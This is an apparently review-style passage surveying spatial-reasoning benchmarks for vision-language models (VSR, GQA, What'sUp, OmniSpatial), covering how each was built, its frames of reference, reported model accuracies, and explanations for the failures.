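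The photographs clearly affect the result. When Rahman and colleagues shrank every picture to 32 × 32 pixels, Qwen3.5-4B fell from 86.5% to 56.8%. At 512 × 512 pixels, its score didn't drop. It still scored 82.8% when a small added network chose a reduced size for each photograph and cut the image input to about a twentieth. Much of NLVR2 evidently doesn't require fine detail, so it is less likely that low resolution alone limited FiLM and MAC.

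A model's prior exposure to NLVR2 is harder to rule out, because the dataset has been public since 2018 and Mantis-Instruct, a collection of training data for VLMs, includes material from it.

Measuring consistency would leave high-scoring models more room to improve. If errors were random, a model with 93.8% accuracy would have a consistency of about 80%, so it would still get at least one answer wrong for a fifth of the sentences. Rahman and colleagues report only accuracy. The NLVR2 team also released scripts that break down a model's score by content for the 800 analysed sentences, which would give a separate score for sentences with spatial relations.

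*Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026), a newer test with questions about several images, scores four skills separately. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro score almost the same overall (63.1% and 64.4%) and on position (67.1% and 66.6%), but on counting GPT-5 scores 49.1% and Gemini 57.5%. NLVR2 combines skills into a single score, so readers could mistake a counting gap like this for a difference in spatial reasoning.

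## VSR: 66 relations and two frames of reference

Visual Spatial Reasoning (VSR) is a set of 10,972 photograph-caption pairs in which each caption states a single relation between two objects, such as "The potted plant is at the right side of the bench". The model has to decide whether the caption is true. Liu and colleagues built VSR to test spatial relations without the counting, negation and complex sentences of NLVR2. VSR's 66 relations include CLEVR's four and others such as "facing", "touching" and "inside". Many of the objects have fronts, so the researchers had to decide whether "left" in a caption means the viewer's left or the object's.

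### One template, two photographs

The photographs come from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which people had already outlined and named the objects. Liu and colleagues made each caption as follows:

1. A program picks two kinds of object, such as a cat and a laptop, and finds the photographs that contain exactly one of each. It drops any in which either object is very small.
2. It draws two of the remaining photographs at random.
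3. An annotator completes the sentence "The cat is … the laptop" with a relation from a fixed list, so that it is true of one photograph and false of the other.
4. At least three other people judge each photograph and caption without seeing the intended label. The researchers keep the item only if at least two thirds of them agree with that label.

This restores a control that NLVR2 lacked. Both photographs show one cat and one laptop, so the annotator can't tell them apart by naming a missing object or by counting. The fixed template also prevents the annotator from describing colour or size.

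The annotators produced 12,809 items, and the final check removed 14% of them. Liu and colleagues examined 100 disagreements and attributed about 30 to mistakes. The rest involved captions that people can reasonably read in different ways. Disagreement was common for vague relations such as "near" and for some that depend on which way an object faces, such as "in front of", but rare for "inside" and "part of".

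Two more annotators later judged 500 of the test items and averaged 95.4%. This is the human score usually cited for VSR, but it covers only captions that had already passed the agreement check.

Liu and colleagues split the data in two ways. The random split has 7,680 items for training, 1,097 for development and 2,195 for testing, and the same kinds of object appear in all three parts. In the other split, each kind of object appears in only one part, so if the training captions mention dogs, the test captions don't. They excluded captions that combine objects from different parts, which leaves 4,713 items for training, 231 for development and 616 for testing. They call this the zero-shot split, although the models still train on VSR captions and only the objects are new.

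### The plant and the bench

In the photograph for the potted-plant caption, the plant is to the left of the bench from the viewer's position. The bench faces the camera, so for someone sitting on it the plant is on the right. Liu and colleagues told annotators to mark a caption as true if it holds in either the viewer's (relative) frame or the object's own (intrinsic) frame, so both "left" and "right" count as true for this plant.

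The outcome depends on which way the bench faces. Suppose the plant stands directly to the viewer's left of the bench:

| The bench faces | Where the plant is from the bench's own side | "Left of the bench" | "Right of the bench" |
|---|---|---|---|
| the camera | right | true | true |
| away from the camera | left | true | false |
| the plant | in front | true | false |
| away from the plant | behind | true | false |

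A model does best under this rule if it evaluates both frames and answers "true" whenever either one fits. The rule also creates a shortcut when a bench faces the camera. Anything directly beside the bench is then left of it in one frame and right of it in the other, so a model that detects the bench's direction can answer "true" without checking which side the plant is on.

A model that uses the viewer's frame will label "right" as false and be marked wrong, even if it has located both objects correctly. All three models that Liu and colleagues trained on VSR answered "false" to this caption, but that answer doesn't show whether they used the viewer's frame or failed to interpret the image correctly.

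The researchers sorted all 616 true captions about left and right by frame, which lets us estimate the size of this penalty. Of these captions, 518 (84%) are true only in the viewer's frame, 68 (11%) only in the object's frame, and 30 (5%) in both. A model with perfect vision would accept 548 of the 616 (89%) if it used only the viewer's frame, and 98 (16%) if it used only the object's frame. It would lose no points on the false captions in either case, because they are false in both frames.

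The 68 captions that the viewer-only model gets wrong are 0.6% of VSR. Most captions whose truth depends on the frame use "left" or "right", so always using the viewer's frame probably lowers overall accuracy by only about one percentage point. This drop matters for a score on left and right alone, but it explains little of the overall gap between models and people.

The annotators' choice of frame varied with the objects. Of the true left-right captions that mentioned a person, 16% held only in the object's own frame, compared with 9% of those that did not.

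### What the 2022 models scored

Liu and colleagues trained LXMERT and two similar models, VisualBERT and ViLT, on VSR. They also tested CLIP without training, by checking whether it gave a higher score to the caption or to a version with the opposite meaning. The accuracies are in per cent:

| System | Random split | Split with new objects |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, untrained | 56.0 | 54.5 |
| VisualBERT | 55.2 | 51.0 |
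| ViLT | 69.3 | 63.0 |
| LXMERT | 70.1 | 61.2 |
| People | 95.4 | – |

If true and false captions are equally common, LXMERT's chance-corrected accuracy on the random split is 0.40, compared with 0.91 for people. VisualBERT did much worse than LXMERT and ViLT, probably because it receives no explicit information about where each part of the image is.

The models were weakest on orientation, where they averaged close to chance. LXMERT, for example, wrongly accepted the caption "The hair drier is facing away from the person". Accuracy on a relation was only weakly related to how often it appeared in the training data, so a shortage of examples doesn't seem to be the reason.

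More recent small models have the same weakness. Islam, Mamo and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial-ViLT*, trained versions of ViLT to reconstruct depth maps, outlines and 3D coordinates as well as judge captions, and then combined them with the original ViLT and LXMERT. These are their test accuracies by category:

| Category | Examples | LXMERT | ViLT | Combined system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | facing, parallel to | 53.3 | 57.7 | 54.7 |
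| Adjacency | attached to, at the left side of | 64.7 | 58.1 | 65.7 |
| Directional | toward, away from | 66.7 | 64.8 | 72.2 |
| Unallocated | next to, opposite to | 67.1 | 64.5 | 72.7 |
| Projective | behind, left of, under | 72.4 | 67.9 | 72.4 |
| Proximity | near, far from | 73.4 | 76.6 | 79.7 |
| Topological | inside, touching | 72.8 | 75.1 | 79.8 |
| All | | 69.9 | 69.8 | 72.6 |

One of the depth-trained models reached 61.0% on orientation by itself, well below the 73–77% it scored on proximity, topological and unallocated relations. The category scores are also unstable. LXMERT got 68% of the orientation captions right on the data that Islam and colleagues used for tuning but 53% on the test data, so the combined system gave it too much weight.

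Captions about left and right were hard even with dedicated training. When Liu and colleagues trained and tested ViLT only on these captions, it scored 54.2%. They first trained another copy to predict which frame of reference made a true caption true, then trained it on the captions. This copy predicted the frame poorly but scored 59.2% on the captions.

On the split with new objects, ViLT lost 6 points and LXMERT lost 9. With 616 test items, the margin of error is about ±4 points, so the size of each drop is uncertain. The smaller training set probably isn't the main cause, because most models had stopped improving after seeing three quarters of it.

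The decline was steepest for proximity, where accuracy fell from nearly 75% to chance. Liu and colleagues suggest that "near" means different distances for different objects, since a person near an oven is usually closer to it than a person near a train. A model that has learned typical distances for one set of objects can't apply them to another.

### A language model that reads coordinates

Azkune, Salaberria and Agirre (2024), in *Grounding Spatial Relations in Text-Only Language Models*, tested how much of VSR a language model can solve without the photographs themselves. They ran an object detector on each photograph and listed the detected objects as text. Before each object's name, they put four numbers giving the left, top, right and bottom edges of a rectangle around it on a 32 × 32 grid. One scene begins "0 3 16 29 horse 14 7 26 31 man". The language model BERT received this list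 with the caption and classified the caption as true or false.

VSR's training set was too small for BERT to learn what the numbers meant. Azkune and colleagues therefore generated simple questions from other COCO photographs, such as "Is man right of horse?", and used fixed rules about the rectangles to answer them. They trained BERT on these before training it on VSR. The table gives its accuracy on VSR's random split:

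| Training | Object names only | Names and locations |
|---|---|---|
| VSR | 62.1 | 61.6 |
| Generated questions, then VSR | 61.8 | 73.7 |

The best of several larger language models reached 74.5%. The models' only information about the image was the detector's list, yet all of them beat LXMERT's 70.1% and the 72.6% that Islam and colleagues later described as state of the art. Azkune and colleagues used an earlier version of VSR with 10,119 items, but LXMERT's score was the same on both versions.

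Text-only models scored 62% from object names alone, so about half of their advantage over guessing doesn't come from locations. Names were this informative even though each caption was originally true of one photograph and false of another. One possible reason is that the agreement check removed some items, leaving their captions with only one label. The other objects in the list may also indicate the kind of scene. ViLT's 69.3% is only about seven points above the names-only score.

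The locations add another 12 points, but not all of this comes from comparing coordinates. Azkune and colleagues also applied their rectangle rules directly to VSR. The rules cover 17 relations, which account for about 38% of the test items. Because the detector's object names often didn't match those in the caption, the rules produced answers for only 25%, and 60.7% of those answers were correct.

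That figure probably understates how well a coordinate comparison could do. The rules divide the space around an object into four equal sectors, so a plant that is further below the bench than to the left of it counts only as "below". They also ignore the object's own frame of reference. Still, for most VSR items, no simple rule about rectangles gives the answer.

BERT went beyond these rules by combining locations with knowledge about objects. Its accuracy on "behind" rose from 60% to 75% after training on the generated questions, although none of those questions was about depth. Azkune and colleagues think it had learned the typical sizes of objects. For example, if a bus takes up less of the picture than a bicycle, the bus is probably further away.

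A VSR score of around 70% is weak evidence that a model uses more than the names and rough positions of the objects in a photograph. Scores well above 75% are harder to explain by that information alone, though a better text-only system might raise this threshold.

### Which frame models use by default

*Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* directly tests whether models keep to the viewer's frame. The researchers rendered scenes in which a basketball moves in 10-degree steps around an object with a clear front, such as a horse, a car or a chair. A person stands nearby, facing the right side of the picture. The models must judge whether the ball is left of, right of, in front of or behind the object.

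They compared each model's probability of answering "yes" with an ideal curve for each frame. If θ is the angle between the ball's position and the exact direction named in the question, the ideal probability is

(1 + cos θ) / 2.

The curve's value is 1 when the ball is exactly in that direction, 0.5 when it is at a right angle, and 0 when it is on the opposite side. The curve that best fits a model's answers shows which frame the model tends to use.

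When no viewpoint was specified, six of the nine models clearly preferred the camera's viewpoint. GPT-4o's average error was 35 percentage points for the camera's frame and 51 for each of the other two, the object's and the other person's. The remaining three models had no clear preference and often misjudged which objects were in the scene.

Naming a different viewpoint in the question hardly helped. When told to use the camera's viewpoint, GPT-4o answered 78.3% of the questions correctly, and InternLM-XComposer2, the best model on this test, answered 85.6% correctly. When told to use the object's or the other person's viewpoint, all nine models scored close to 50%. Explaining VSR's either-frame rule in the prompt would probably not have helped them much, because they could not reliably work out the object's frame.

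GPT-4o also kept to the English convention for the viewer's frame when the questions were in Tamil or Hausa.

Newer models still tend to answer from the camera's view. *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2026) asked 103 models how a string of characters looks from a monkey's position. In 75.9% of all answers, the models gave the string as it appears from the camera. Some models that wrote out their reasoning made the same error.

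*AlloEgo-VLM* (2026) avoids VSR's ambiguity by scoring the two frames separately. A language model grades the viewer-centred and object-centred parts of an answer, each out of ten. A separate check records whether the answer names its frame with a phrase such as "from the perspective of". A model that describes the plant correctly only from the camera's position gets credit for the viewer-centred part and a low score for the object-centred part.

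### Scores since 2022

General-purpose VLMs have since outperformed both LXMERT and the text-only models. Two papers from April 2025 report VSR accuracies for a range of them. *PerceptionLM* (2025) introduces PLM, a family of open models. In *SpaRE*, Ogezi and Shi (2025) trained versions of Qwen2-VL on 3.4 million spatial questions and answers that a language model had extracted from detailed image descriptions.

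| Model | *PerceptionLM* | Ogezi and Shi |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 73.0 | 70.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74.8 | – |
| GPT-4o | 78.0 | 79.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.3 | – |
| SpaRE-2B | – | 80.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | – | 82.3 |
| PLM-8B | 82.8 | – |
| SpaRE-7B | – | 85.4 |
| People | – | 95.4 |

The two papers' scores differ by one to three points on the models they share, so small gaps between a score from one paper and a score from the other mean little. The best score is still ten points below the human score, so VSR was not saturated in early 2025. Much stronger models have come out since, but VSR scores for them are hard to find.

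Ogezi and Shi's extra training raised the smaller Qwen2-VL model's score by 10.5 points and the larger one's by 3.1. They attribute the models' weakness to a lack of spatial examples in ordinary training data, where the most common 17% of relations make up over 90% of the examples and "facing" and "opposite" are rare. Liu and colleagues' finding that a relation's frequency made little difference may not contradict this, because they counted examples within VSR's small training set, and a model may need far more examples of "facing" than VSR contains. The SpaRE models still had trouble taking another person's viewpoint, which Ogezi and Shi attribute to descriptions written from the camera's position.

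Some of these scores also reflect training on VSR itself. PLM's training data includes 2,157 VSR samples. For InternVL2, another open VLM, Ogezi and Shi list 7,700 VSR examples, about as many as the random split's training set contains. Such training makes the split with new objects an unreliable test, because both splits draw on the same items. A model trained on the random split's training set has probably already seen about 70% of the other split's test items.

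A score on a reworded version of VSR is not comparable with these figures. In *Re-ranking Reasoning Context with Tree Search Makes Large Vision-Language Models Stronger*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a compressed Qwen2-VL-7B on a multiple-choice version. It scored 51.2% without examples and 56.0% with solved examples chosen by their method. The same model scored 82.3% in Ogezi and Shi's test, but that test used true/false captions, which have a different chance level.

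## GQA and What'sUp: separating the preposition from everything else

Each VSR caption states a single relation, but the photographs show everyday scenes, and a language model could judge 62% of the captions correctly from the object names alone. What'sUp (2023) removes that cue with photographs of the same two objects in four arrangements, so that only the preposition in the caption changes. It was partly a response to GQA (2019), a far larger dataset that applies CLEVR's way of generating questions to photographs. A GQA question that contains "left" usually tests several other skills too.

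### GQA: programs for photographs

CLEVR's generator could write correct questions because it had a record of every object it placed. Photographs come with no such record, so *GQA* (Hudson and Manning, 2019) started from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with scene graphs written by human annotators. The annotators had used their own words, so Hudson and Manning reduced the vocabulary to 2,690 standard terms, deleted relations that looked wrong or unnatural, and added information about position.

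A program then turned the graphs into questions:

1. It picks an object, an object with an attribute, or two objects and the relation between them.
2. It picks one of 524 question patterns, such as one that asks which of two colours an object has.
3. It fills in the blanks from the graph. It can refer to an object directly ("the apple") or by way of another object ("the apple to the left of the white refrigerator"), which adds a step.
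4. If the question needs a wrong alternative, it picks a plausible one. For a girl eating cake, it might ask whether she is eating ice cream.

GQA initially had 22.7 million questions about 113,018 photographs, each with a functional program as in CLEVR. The answers were lopsided because most tomatoes are red and most tables are wooden. Hudson and Manning therefore grouped the questions by subject and kind of answer, such as the colour of apples, and discarded questions with common answers until the answers in each group were more evenly distributed. The balanced version has 1.7 million questions. They deliberately kept the answers in their original order of frequency, so common knowledge still helps a model guess.

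These are some of the accuracies they report, in per cent. "Binary" questions have two possible answers, and the relation questions include nonspatial ones, such as what a girl is wearing.

| Questions | LSTM (blind) | MAC | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 41.1 | 54.1 | 89.3 |
| Binary | 61.9 | 71.2 | 91.2 |
| Open | 22.7 | 38.9 | 87.4 |
| Relations | 33.2 | 46.2 | 89.2 |

MAC, which had scored 98.9% on CLEVR, closed only 27% of the gap between the blind LSTM and people.

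People may miss some of the ten points because some reference answers are wrong. *CHIRP* (2025) checked 100 random GQA questions and found that nine had wrong reference answers. It concludes that two models within three points of each other could be equally good.

A high GQA score can also hide a fixed preference for one answer. In *Describe, Don't Decide*, Wu and Latecki (2026) gave eight open models 670 GQA questions about whether two things have the same colour or material. The two things differ in about three quarters of the questions, so a model that always answers "different" scores about 75%. Qwen3.5-9B had the highest accuracy, 79.1%, but it was right on 97.0% of the pairs that differ and only 25.6% of those that match. Asking about each thing separately and comparing the two descriptions gave the right answer to 66.3% of the questions that the models had answered wrongly, so the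 models often had the visual information they needed.

### What else a GQA question tests

Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, found that over 92% of the questions in GQA's validation set combine several kinds of reasoning. One of their examples is the question of whether there are men to the left of the person holding the umbrella. A model has to find the umbrella, work out who is holding it, find the men, and then compare positions. A model that understands "left" can still fail by picking the wrong person, and if there are no men in the picture, a model can answer correctly without comparing positions.

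They therefore built three test sets that leave out the other steps. In each, the model receives an image and two or four captions that differ only in the preposition, and must pick the right one.

### One mug, four photographs

What'sUp consists of 820 photographs in 205 sets of four. The researchers used a tripod and kept the lighting and background nearly constant, so almost nothing changes within a set except the position of one object. In Subset A, an object such as a mug is on, under, left of or right of a table, chair or armchair. In Subset B, two objects of more similar size are on a black tabletop, with one left of, right of, behind or in front of the other.

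Some of these arrangements are hard to find in existing pictures. A Google image search for a mug under a table returned no accurate results, and the researchers had to put a dog on a table themselves to photograph it there.

Each of the four captions is true of exactly one photograph in the set, so a system that sees only the text scores 25%, the chance level. The four photographs show the same objects in the same number, so a model can't use the shortcuts that NLVR2 allowed. A model that assumes mugs stand on tables gets one photograph right and three wrong.

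The absolute-position shortcut from CLEVR is harder to rule out. If the table is near the middle of the picture, a mug to its left is also in the left half, and a model could choose "left of" from the mug's position alone.

The other two sets are ordinary photographs. COCO-spatial has 2,687 images from COCO, which also supplied VSR's images, and GQA-spatial has 1,451 from GQA's validation set. Every object named in a caption takes up at least 3% of the picture. For GQA-spatial, the researchers also removed ambiguous images by hand and kept a description such as "white car" only if the colour made no difference to the answer.

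In an ordinary scene, a cup can be both left of a plate and above it. The captions in these two sets therefore come in opposing pairs, such as "left" and "right", and chance is 50%. Some items name only one object and test its absolute position in the picture rather than its relation to another object.

### Scores in 2023

Kamath and her co-authors tested 18 models. For most of them, the caption with the highest matching score counted as the model's choice. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent:

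| Model | What'sUp | COCO-spatial | GQA-spatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 26.1 | 49.5 | 47.3 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 31.0 | 47.4 | 46.9 |
| BLIP2-ITM | 37.6 | 53.0 | 49.8 |
| XVLM-COCO | 42.1 | 71.0 | 68.1 |
| BLIP-VQA | 47.8 | 62.0 | 58.4 |
| People | 100.0 | 97.3 | 99.0 |

Twelve of the 18 models scored less than ten points above chance on What'sUp, and thirteen were within five points of chance on COCO-spatial. BLIP-VQA, a version of BLIP trained for visual question answering, scored highest on What'sUp. It came close to human accuracy on VQAv2, the balanced dataset by Goyal and colleagues, but its chance-corrected accuracy on What'sUp was only 0.30.

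The larger CLIP model (ViT-L/14) did no better on average than the smaller one. XVLM did best on the two sets of ordinary photographs. Kamath and colleagues think this is because its developers trained it on descriptions of marked regions as well as whole images.

The human figures come from experts who judged, for 100 items per set, whether the correct caption was an obvious choice. This is slightly easier than picking a caption without knowing the answer, but the difference probably matters little for items this simple.

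### Pair and set accuracy

Because What'sUp shows the same objects in every arrangement, it allows two stricter measures. For pair accuracy, a model gets credit only if it is right on both photographs with opposite prepositions, such as the mug on the table and the mug under it. For set accuracy, it must be right on all four photographs. Set accuracy resembles consistency in NLVR2, except that each photograph in a set has a different correct caption.

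Random guessing gives a pair accuracy of 0.25², or 6.3%, and a set accuracy of 0.25⁴, or 0.4%. The next table compares these accuracies with those of some hypothetical strategies and with those of two real models on Subset A. All figures are percentages.

| Strategy or model | Single photographs | Pairs | Sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess at random | 25.0 | 6.3 | 0.4 |
| Always choose "on" | 25.0 | 0 | 0 |
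| Tell vertical from horizontal, then always choose "on" or "left" | 50.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Solve on and under, otherwise always choose "left" | 75.0 | 50.0 | 0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 30.3 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| BLIP-VQA | 57.8 | 44.2 | 1.9 |

A model can score 75% on individual photographs without getting every photograph right in any set. A model that always prefers the same preposition gets one photograph in each pair wrong, so it scores zero on the stricter measures.

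CLIP's pair accuracy is well below the 6.3% expected from guessing, which suggests that it favors the same prepositions regardless of the photograph. Kamath and colleagues inspected the errors and found that some models chose the same one or two prepositions for every photograph, while others seemed to choose at random.

BLIP-VQA's figures imply that it got exactly one of the two pairs right in about 85% of the sets (2 × 44.2 − 2 × 1.9). That would fit a model that can tell "on" from "under" but not "left" from "right", or the other way round. Its 57.8% accuracy on single photographs does not show this pattern.

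### The colour control

Low scores on What'sUp could also mean that the models cannot handle four nearly identical captions, or do not recognise the objects. To check, Kamath and colleagues edited photographs of 25 objects from What'sUp to make each object red, yellow, green or blue. Four CLIP-type models then had to choose among four captions that differed only in the colour. They averaged 100%, so the caption format was not the problem for these models. They averaged 31% on 25 sets of the ordinary photographs, where the captions differed in the preposition.

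A second test examined how CLIP stores the two kinds of information. CLIP turns each picture into a vector, and differences between vectors can sometimes stand for a concept. If they did so for "on" and "under", then

mug on table − mug under table + bowl under table

would give a vector closest to the picture of the bowl on the table, and not to the other three pictures of the bowl. This worked for only 9% of 7,200 such combinations, but the same calculation with colours worked for 61%. The 9% is even lower than the 25% expected from a random choice among the four pictures. A likely reason is that the first two vectors nearly cancel out, which leaves the result closest to the bowl under the table.

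### The caption-data explanation

Kamath and colleagues suggest that spatial words were rare in the models' training data. They searched LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned web images that OpenCLIP's developers used to train their versions of CLIP. Common spatial prepositions appeared in about 0.2% of the captions, excluding non-spatial uses such as "under $25". "To the left of" appeared in about five captions per million.

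Caption writers have good reasons to leave out spatial words. Some relations are obvious, such as a house being above the water, and others seldom matter, such as which side of the knife the fork is on. When spatial words do appear, they can be ambiguous, because "left" may mean the viewer's left or the left of a person in the picture.

CLIP's training method adds to the problem. The model learns to match each image in a large batch with its own caption. To pick out the caption about a Bernese mountain dog, it may have to distinguish that breed from other dogs in the batch. But a batch rarely contains two captions that differ only in a preposition, so a model can do well in training while ignoring prepositions.

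One experiment supports the idea that frequency matters. "Background" appears in 0.84% of LAION's captions, about four times as often as all the spatial prepositions together. For photographs of one object behind another, two CLIP models averaged 52% accuracy when the captions used "behind" and 67% when they used "in the background", where chance is 50%. The researchers found no other spatial word frequent enough to repeat the test with.

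Adding more spatial captions did not solve the problem. Further training on 300,000 examples made like COCO-spatial and GQA-spatial raised a CLIP model's scores on those two sets to 63.9% and 59.5%, but lowered its What'sUp score from 31.0% to 26.7%. Training on four million LAION captions with prepositions made almost no difference. The researchers then paired each of these captions with a false copy containing the opposite preposition. CLIP learned to narrow the choice to the two versions but could not learn which was correct. This suggests that CLIP's design or training objective is also part of the problem.

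A follow-up by Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, draws on the linguistics of conversation. People tend to leave out what their audience does not need, so they write "a cat and a dog" unless the position matters. Larger collections of such captions leave out the same information. The researchers compared 32 OpenCLIP models, trained on between 80 million and two billion image-caption pairs, and found that more computing power did not improve performance on What'sUp's Subset A. They also had people caption 100 photographs under two sets of instructions. Spatial relations appeared in 8% of the captions written under COCO's instructions and 21% of those written under the instructions for PixMo, a newer collection that asks for objects' positions.

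The same study estimates how much of several models' training text describes a spatial relation that is visible in the image. The scores below are for Subset A, in per cent:

| Model | Spatial share of training text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.1 | 30.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4.7 | 37.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 4.7 | 61.7 |
| Molmo 7B-D | 2.2 | 87.6 |

These figures only partly support the explanation. The two LLaVA models share their training data but differ by 24 points, so size matters for this kind of model. Molmo scores far higher than either, with less than half the share of spatial text. Its training data also includes the coordinates of objects, which the estimate leaves out. Any data that ties words to places in the picture may therefore help, which would also explain XVLM's lead in 2023.

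### When an option misleads the model

Some newer models seem to fail for a different reason. *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models on computer-drawn scenes with two objects. The researchers counted an item as correct only if the model was right for every order of the options. In 55 combinations of model, scene type and relation, accuracy was 100% when the model chose between two words, such as "left" and "right", but fell to 20% or less when the researchers added a third, such as "behind".

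In these cases, a spatial word as the third option lowered accuracy by 97.8 points on average, while an irrelevant word such as "violin" lowered it by 16.7, so the mere presence of a third option does not explain the drop. A probe of the models' internal activations recovered the correct relation for 99.8% of the wrong answers, which indicates that the models still encoded how the objects were arranged. Ma and colleagues selected these cases because they were extreme, so the figures do not show how common the problem is.

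They also retrained only the language part of each model, using pictures of a single pair of shapes. This raised accuracy by up to 68 points on a four-option test from What'sUp's Subset B, though the models had learned almost nothing new about images. A low What'sUp score can therefore come from a bias toward certain words, even when the model has perceived the arrangement correctly. COCO-spatial is less exposed to this bias because its two captions are always opposites.

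### Newer models

Deng, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Space?*, ran newer models on all three test sets. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Subset A | Sets, A | Subset B | Sets, B | COCO-spatial | GQA-spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.8 | 48.5 | 62.7 | 5.9 | 63.3 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 98.1 | 93.2 | 87.7 | 59.8 | 92.5 | 91.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 99.5 | 99.0 | 97.8 | 91.2 | 85.5 | 88.9 |
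| Qwen3-VL-32B | 99.5 | 99.0 | 99.3 | 97.1 | 87.2 | 93.1 |
| GPT-5 | 99.5 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 98.0 | 96.8 | 97.9 |

What'sUp is saturated. GPT-5 gets nearly every set right, and on Subset A so does an open model with only 4 billion parameters. Some models still differ much more in set accuracy than in accuracy on single photographs. On Subset B, Qwen2.5-VL-32B is 10 points behind Qwen3-VL-4B on single photographs but 31 points behind on sets.

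The ordinary photographs remain harder for some models. Qwen3-VL-32B has a chance-corrected accuracy of about 0.99 on What'sUp and 0.74 on COCO-spatial, perhaps because COCO's scenes are more cluttered.

The scores also depend on how researchers run the test. GPT-4o scored 82.8% on Subset A here but 91.5% in the 2026 study by Kamath and colleagues, and neither paper explains the difference.

### What the photographs leave out

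What'sUp is tightly controlled but narrow in range. Each photograph has two prominent objects, a plain background and four possible answers. Deng and colleagues made a somewhat broader test from photographs of real rooms, with six relations between two objects and a chance level of 16.7%. GPT-5 scored 87.0%, Qwen3-VL-32B 76.0% and GPT-4o 55.8%. The test has no human score, so some of the drop from What'sUp may come from unclear items.

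Cui and colleagues point out that in Subset A of What'sUp, "on" and "under" involve support, while "left" and "right" involve only direction. A model that does better on "on" and "under" may have learned to recognize one object resting on another rather than to compare heights. They also note that the photographs in a set are not independent, so the margin of error is wider than it would be for 820 independent items.

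All three test sets use the viewer's frame of reference, as CLEVR does. This is the natural choice for a mug beside another small object, but chairs and armchairs have fronts, so "left" can also mean the chair's own left. If an armchair faces the camera, VSR would accept both "left" and "right" for a mug beside it, while What'sUp accepts only the viewer's side. A perfect score therefore does not show whether a model can take another viewpoint.

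*Allocentric Perceiver* (2026) notes that training data rarely separates the viewer's frame from the object's, and that models trained for spatial reasoning improve mostly on questions from the camera's view. *AlloEgo-VLM* also attributes the problem to a shortage of training data about frames of reference and the directions objects face.

What'sUp also never requires a model to relate two views of the same scene. Deng and colleagues tested this ability with pairs of photographs taken from different positions in a room, asking the model which way the camera had moved. Random answers would score 0.50. People scored 0.91, and GPT-5 scored between 0.64 and 0.66. Most other models scored close to 0.50 or below it, including Qwen3-VL-32B, which had solved at least 97% of the sets in each half of What'sUp.

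## OmniSpatial and SpatiaLab: broader photograph tests and the effect of answer format

The benchmarks OmniSpatial (2025) and SpatiaLab (2026) cover a much wider range of spatial questions than earlier photograph tests, from reading maps and mirrors to predicting whether a stack will fall. Their developers wanted harder tests because models were doing very well on simple ones, as GPT-5 did on What'sUp. The best models of 2025 scored well below people on both new benchmarks. SpatiaLab also includes each question with and without answer options, to measure how much the options help.

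### From "right of" to "right of the rider"

*OmniSpatial* (Jia, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from spring 2025, scored over 90% on two older benchmarks, EmbSpatial-Bench and SpatialBot-Bench. EmbSpatial-Bench has about 3,600 template questions about indoor scenes, and SpatialBot-Bench has 360 handwritten ones. *SpatiaLab* (Wasi, Faisal and colleagues, 2026) lists 49.11% as the best baseline score on EmbSpatial-Bench, which came out in 2024, so progress had been fast.

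Jia and colleagues illustrate the older style of question with the template "Is A on the right of B?" A model can answer this by finding two objects and comparing their positions from the camera's viewpoint. One OmniSpatial question instead asks where a white electric car is for someone riding the pictured tricycle, with the options left, right, forward and backward. The model has to find both vehicles, determine which way the tricycle points, and work out the car's direction from the rider's viewpoint.

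Another question is how long a woman in a kimono would take to reach a traffic light at 1 metre per second. The answer is 26.5 seconds, so the light must be 26.5 metres away. Few people could estimate that distance exactly, but a rough estimate is enough because the other options are 1.9, 12.7 and 13 seconds. A model might also rule out 12.7 and 13 without using the photograph, since nobody can tell those two distances apart by eye.

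### How the OmniSpatial team wrote its questions

OmniSpatial's images come from four kinds of source:

- photographs from the web, found with searches that filtered out AI-generated pictures
- public tests of spatial ability
- driving tests, including questions from at least three countries and frames from U.S. test videos
- two existing datasets, one with depth measurements and one that shows hands using objects.

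Six trained annotators, initially the researchers themselves, wrote and checked questions with two or four answer options. Their agreement was 0.84 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

OmniSpatial has about 8,400 questions, with about 1,500 in the main test set and the other 6,900 for training. The training questions include material from four other benchmarks. The 50 task types fall into four dimensions. Dynamic reasoning covers movement and handling, such as whether a suitcase fits into a luggage compartment. Spatial interaction covers traffic, maps and locating things. Complex logic consists of abstract puzzles, such as which solid a flat pattern folds into. Perspective taking involves working out how a scene looks from a particular position.

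For the human score, three graduate students from a group of six answered each question, and the majority answer counted. One person would probably score a little lower, since a majority vote removes individual slips. The paper reports overall human accuracy as 92.6% in its table but about 89% in the accompanying text.

These are the accuracies in per cent, averaged over five runs for each model:

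| Dimension | People | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | InternVL3-78B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic reasoning | 95.2 | 69.0 | 69.5 | 63.5 |
| Spatial interaction | 93.5 | 65.1 | 67.4 | 55.6 |
| Complex logic | 87.9 | 34.9 | 39.1 | 28.9 |
| Perspective taking | 94.4 | 57.9 | 50.0 | 49.6 |

The models are not near human level on any of the four dimensions. The better of these models trails people by about 26 points on the first two and 49 points on complex logic. Assuming a chance level of 25%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's chance-corrected accuracy on complex logic is only 0.19, compared with 0.84 for people. The chance level may be somewhat higher, because some OmniSpatial questions have only two options.

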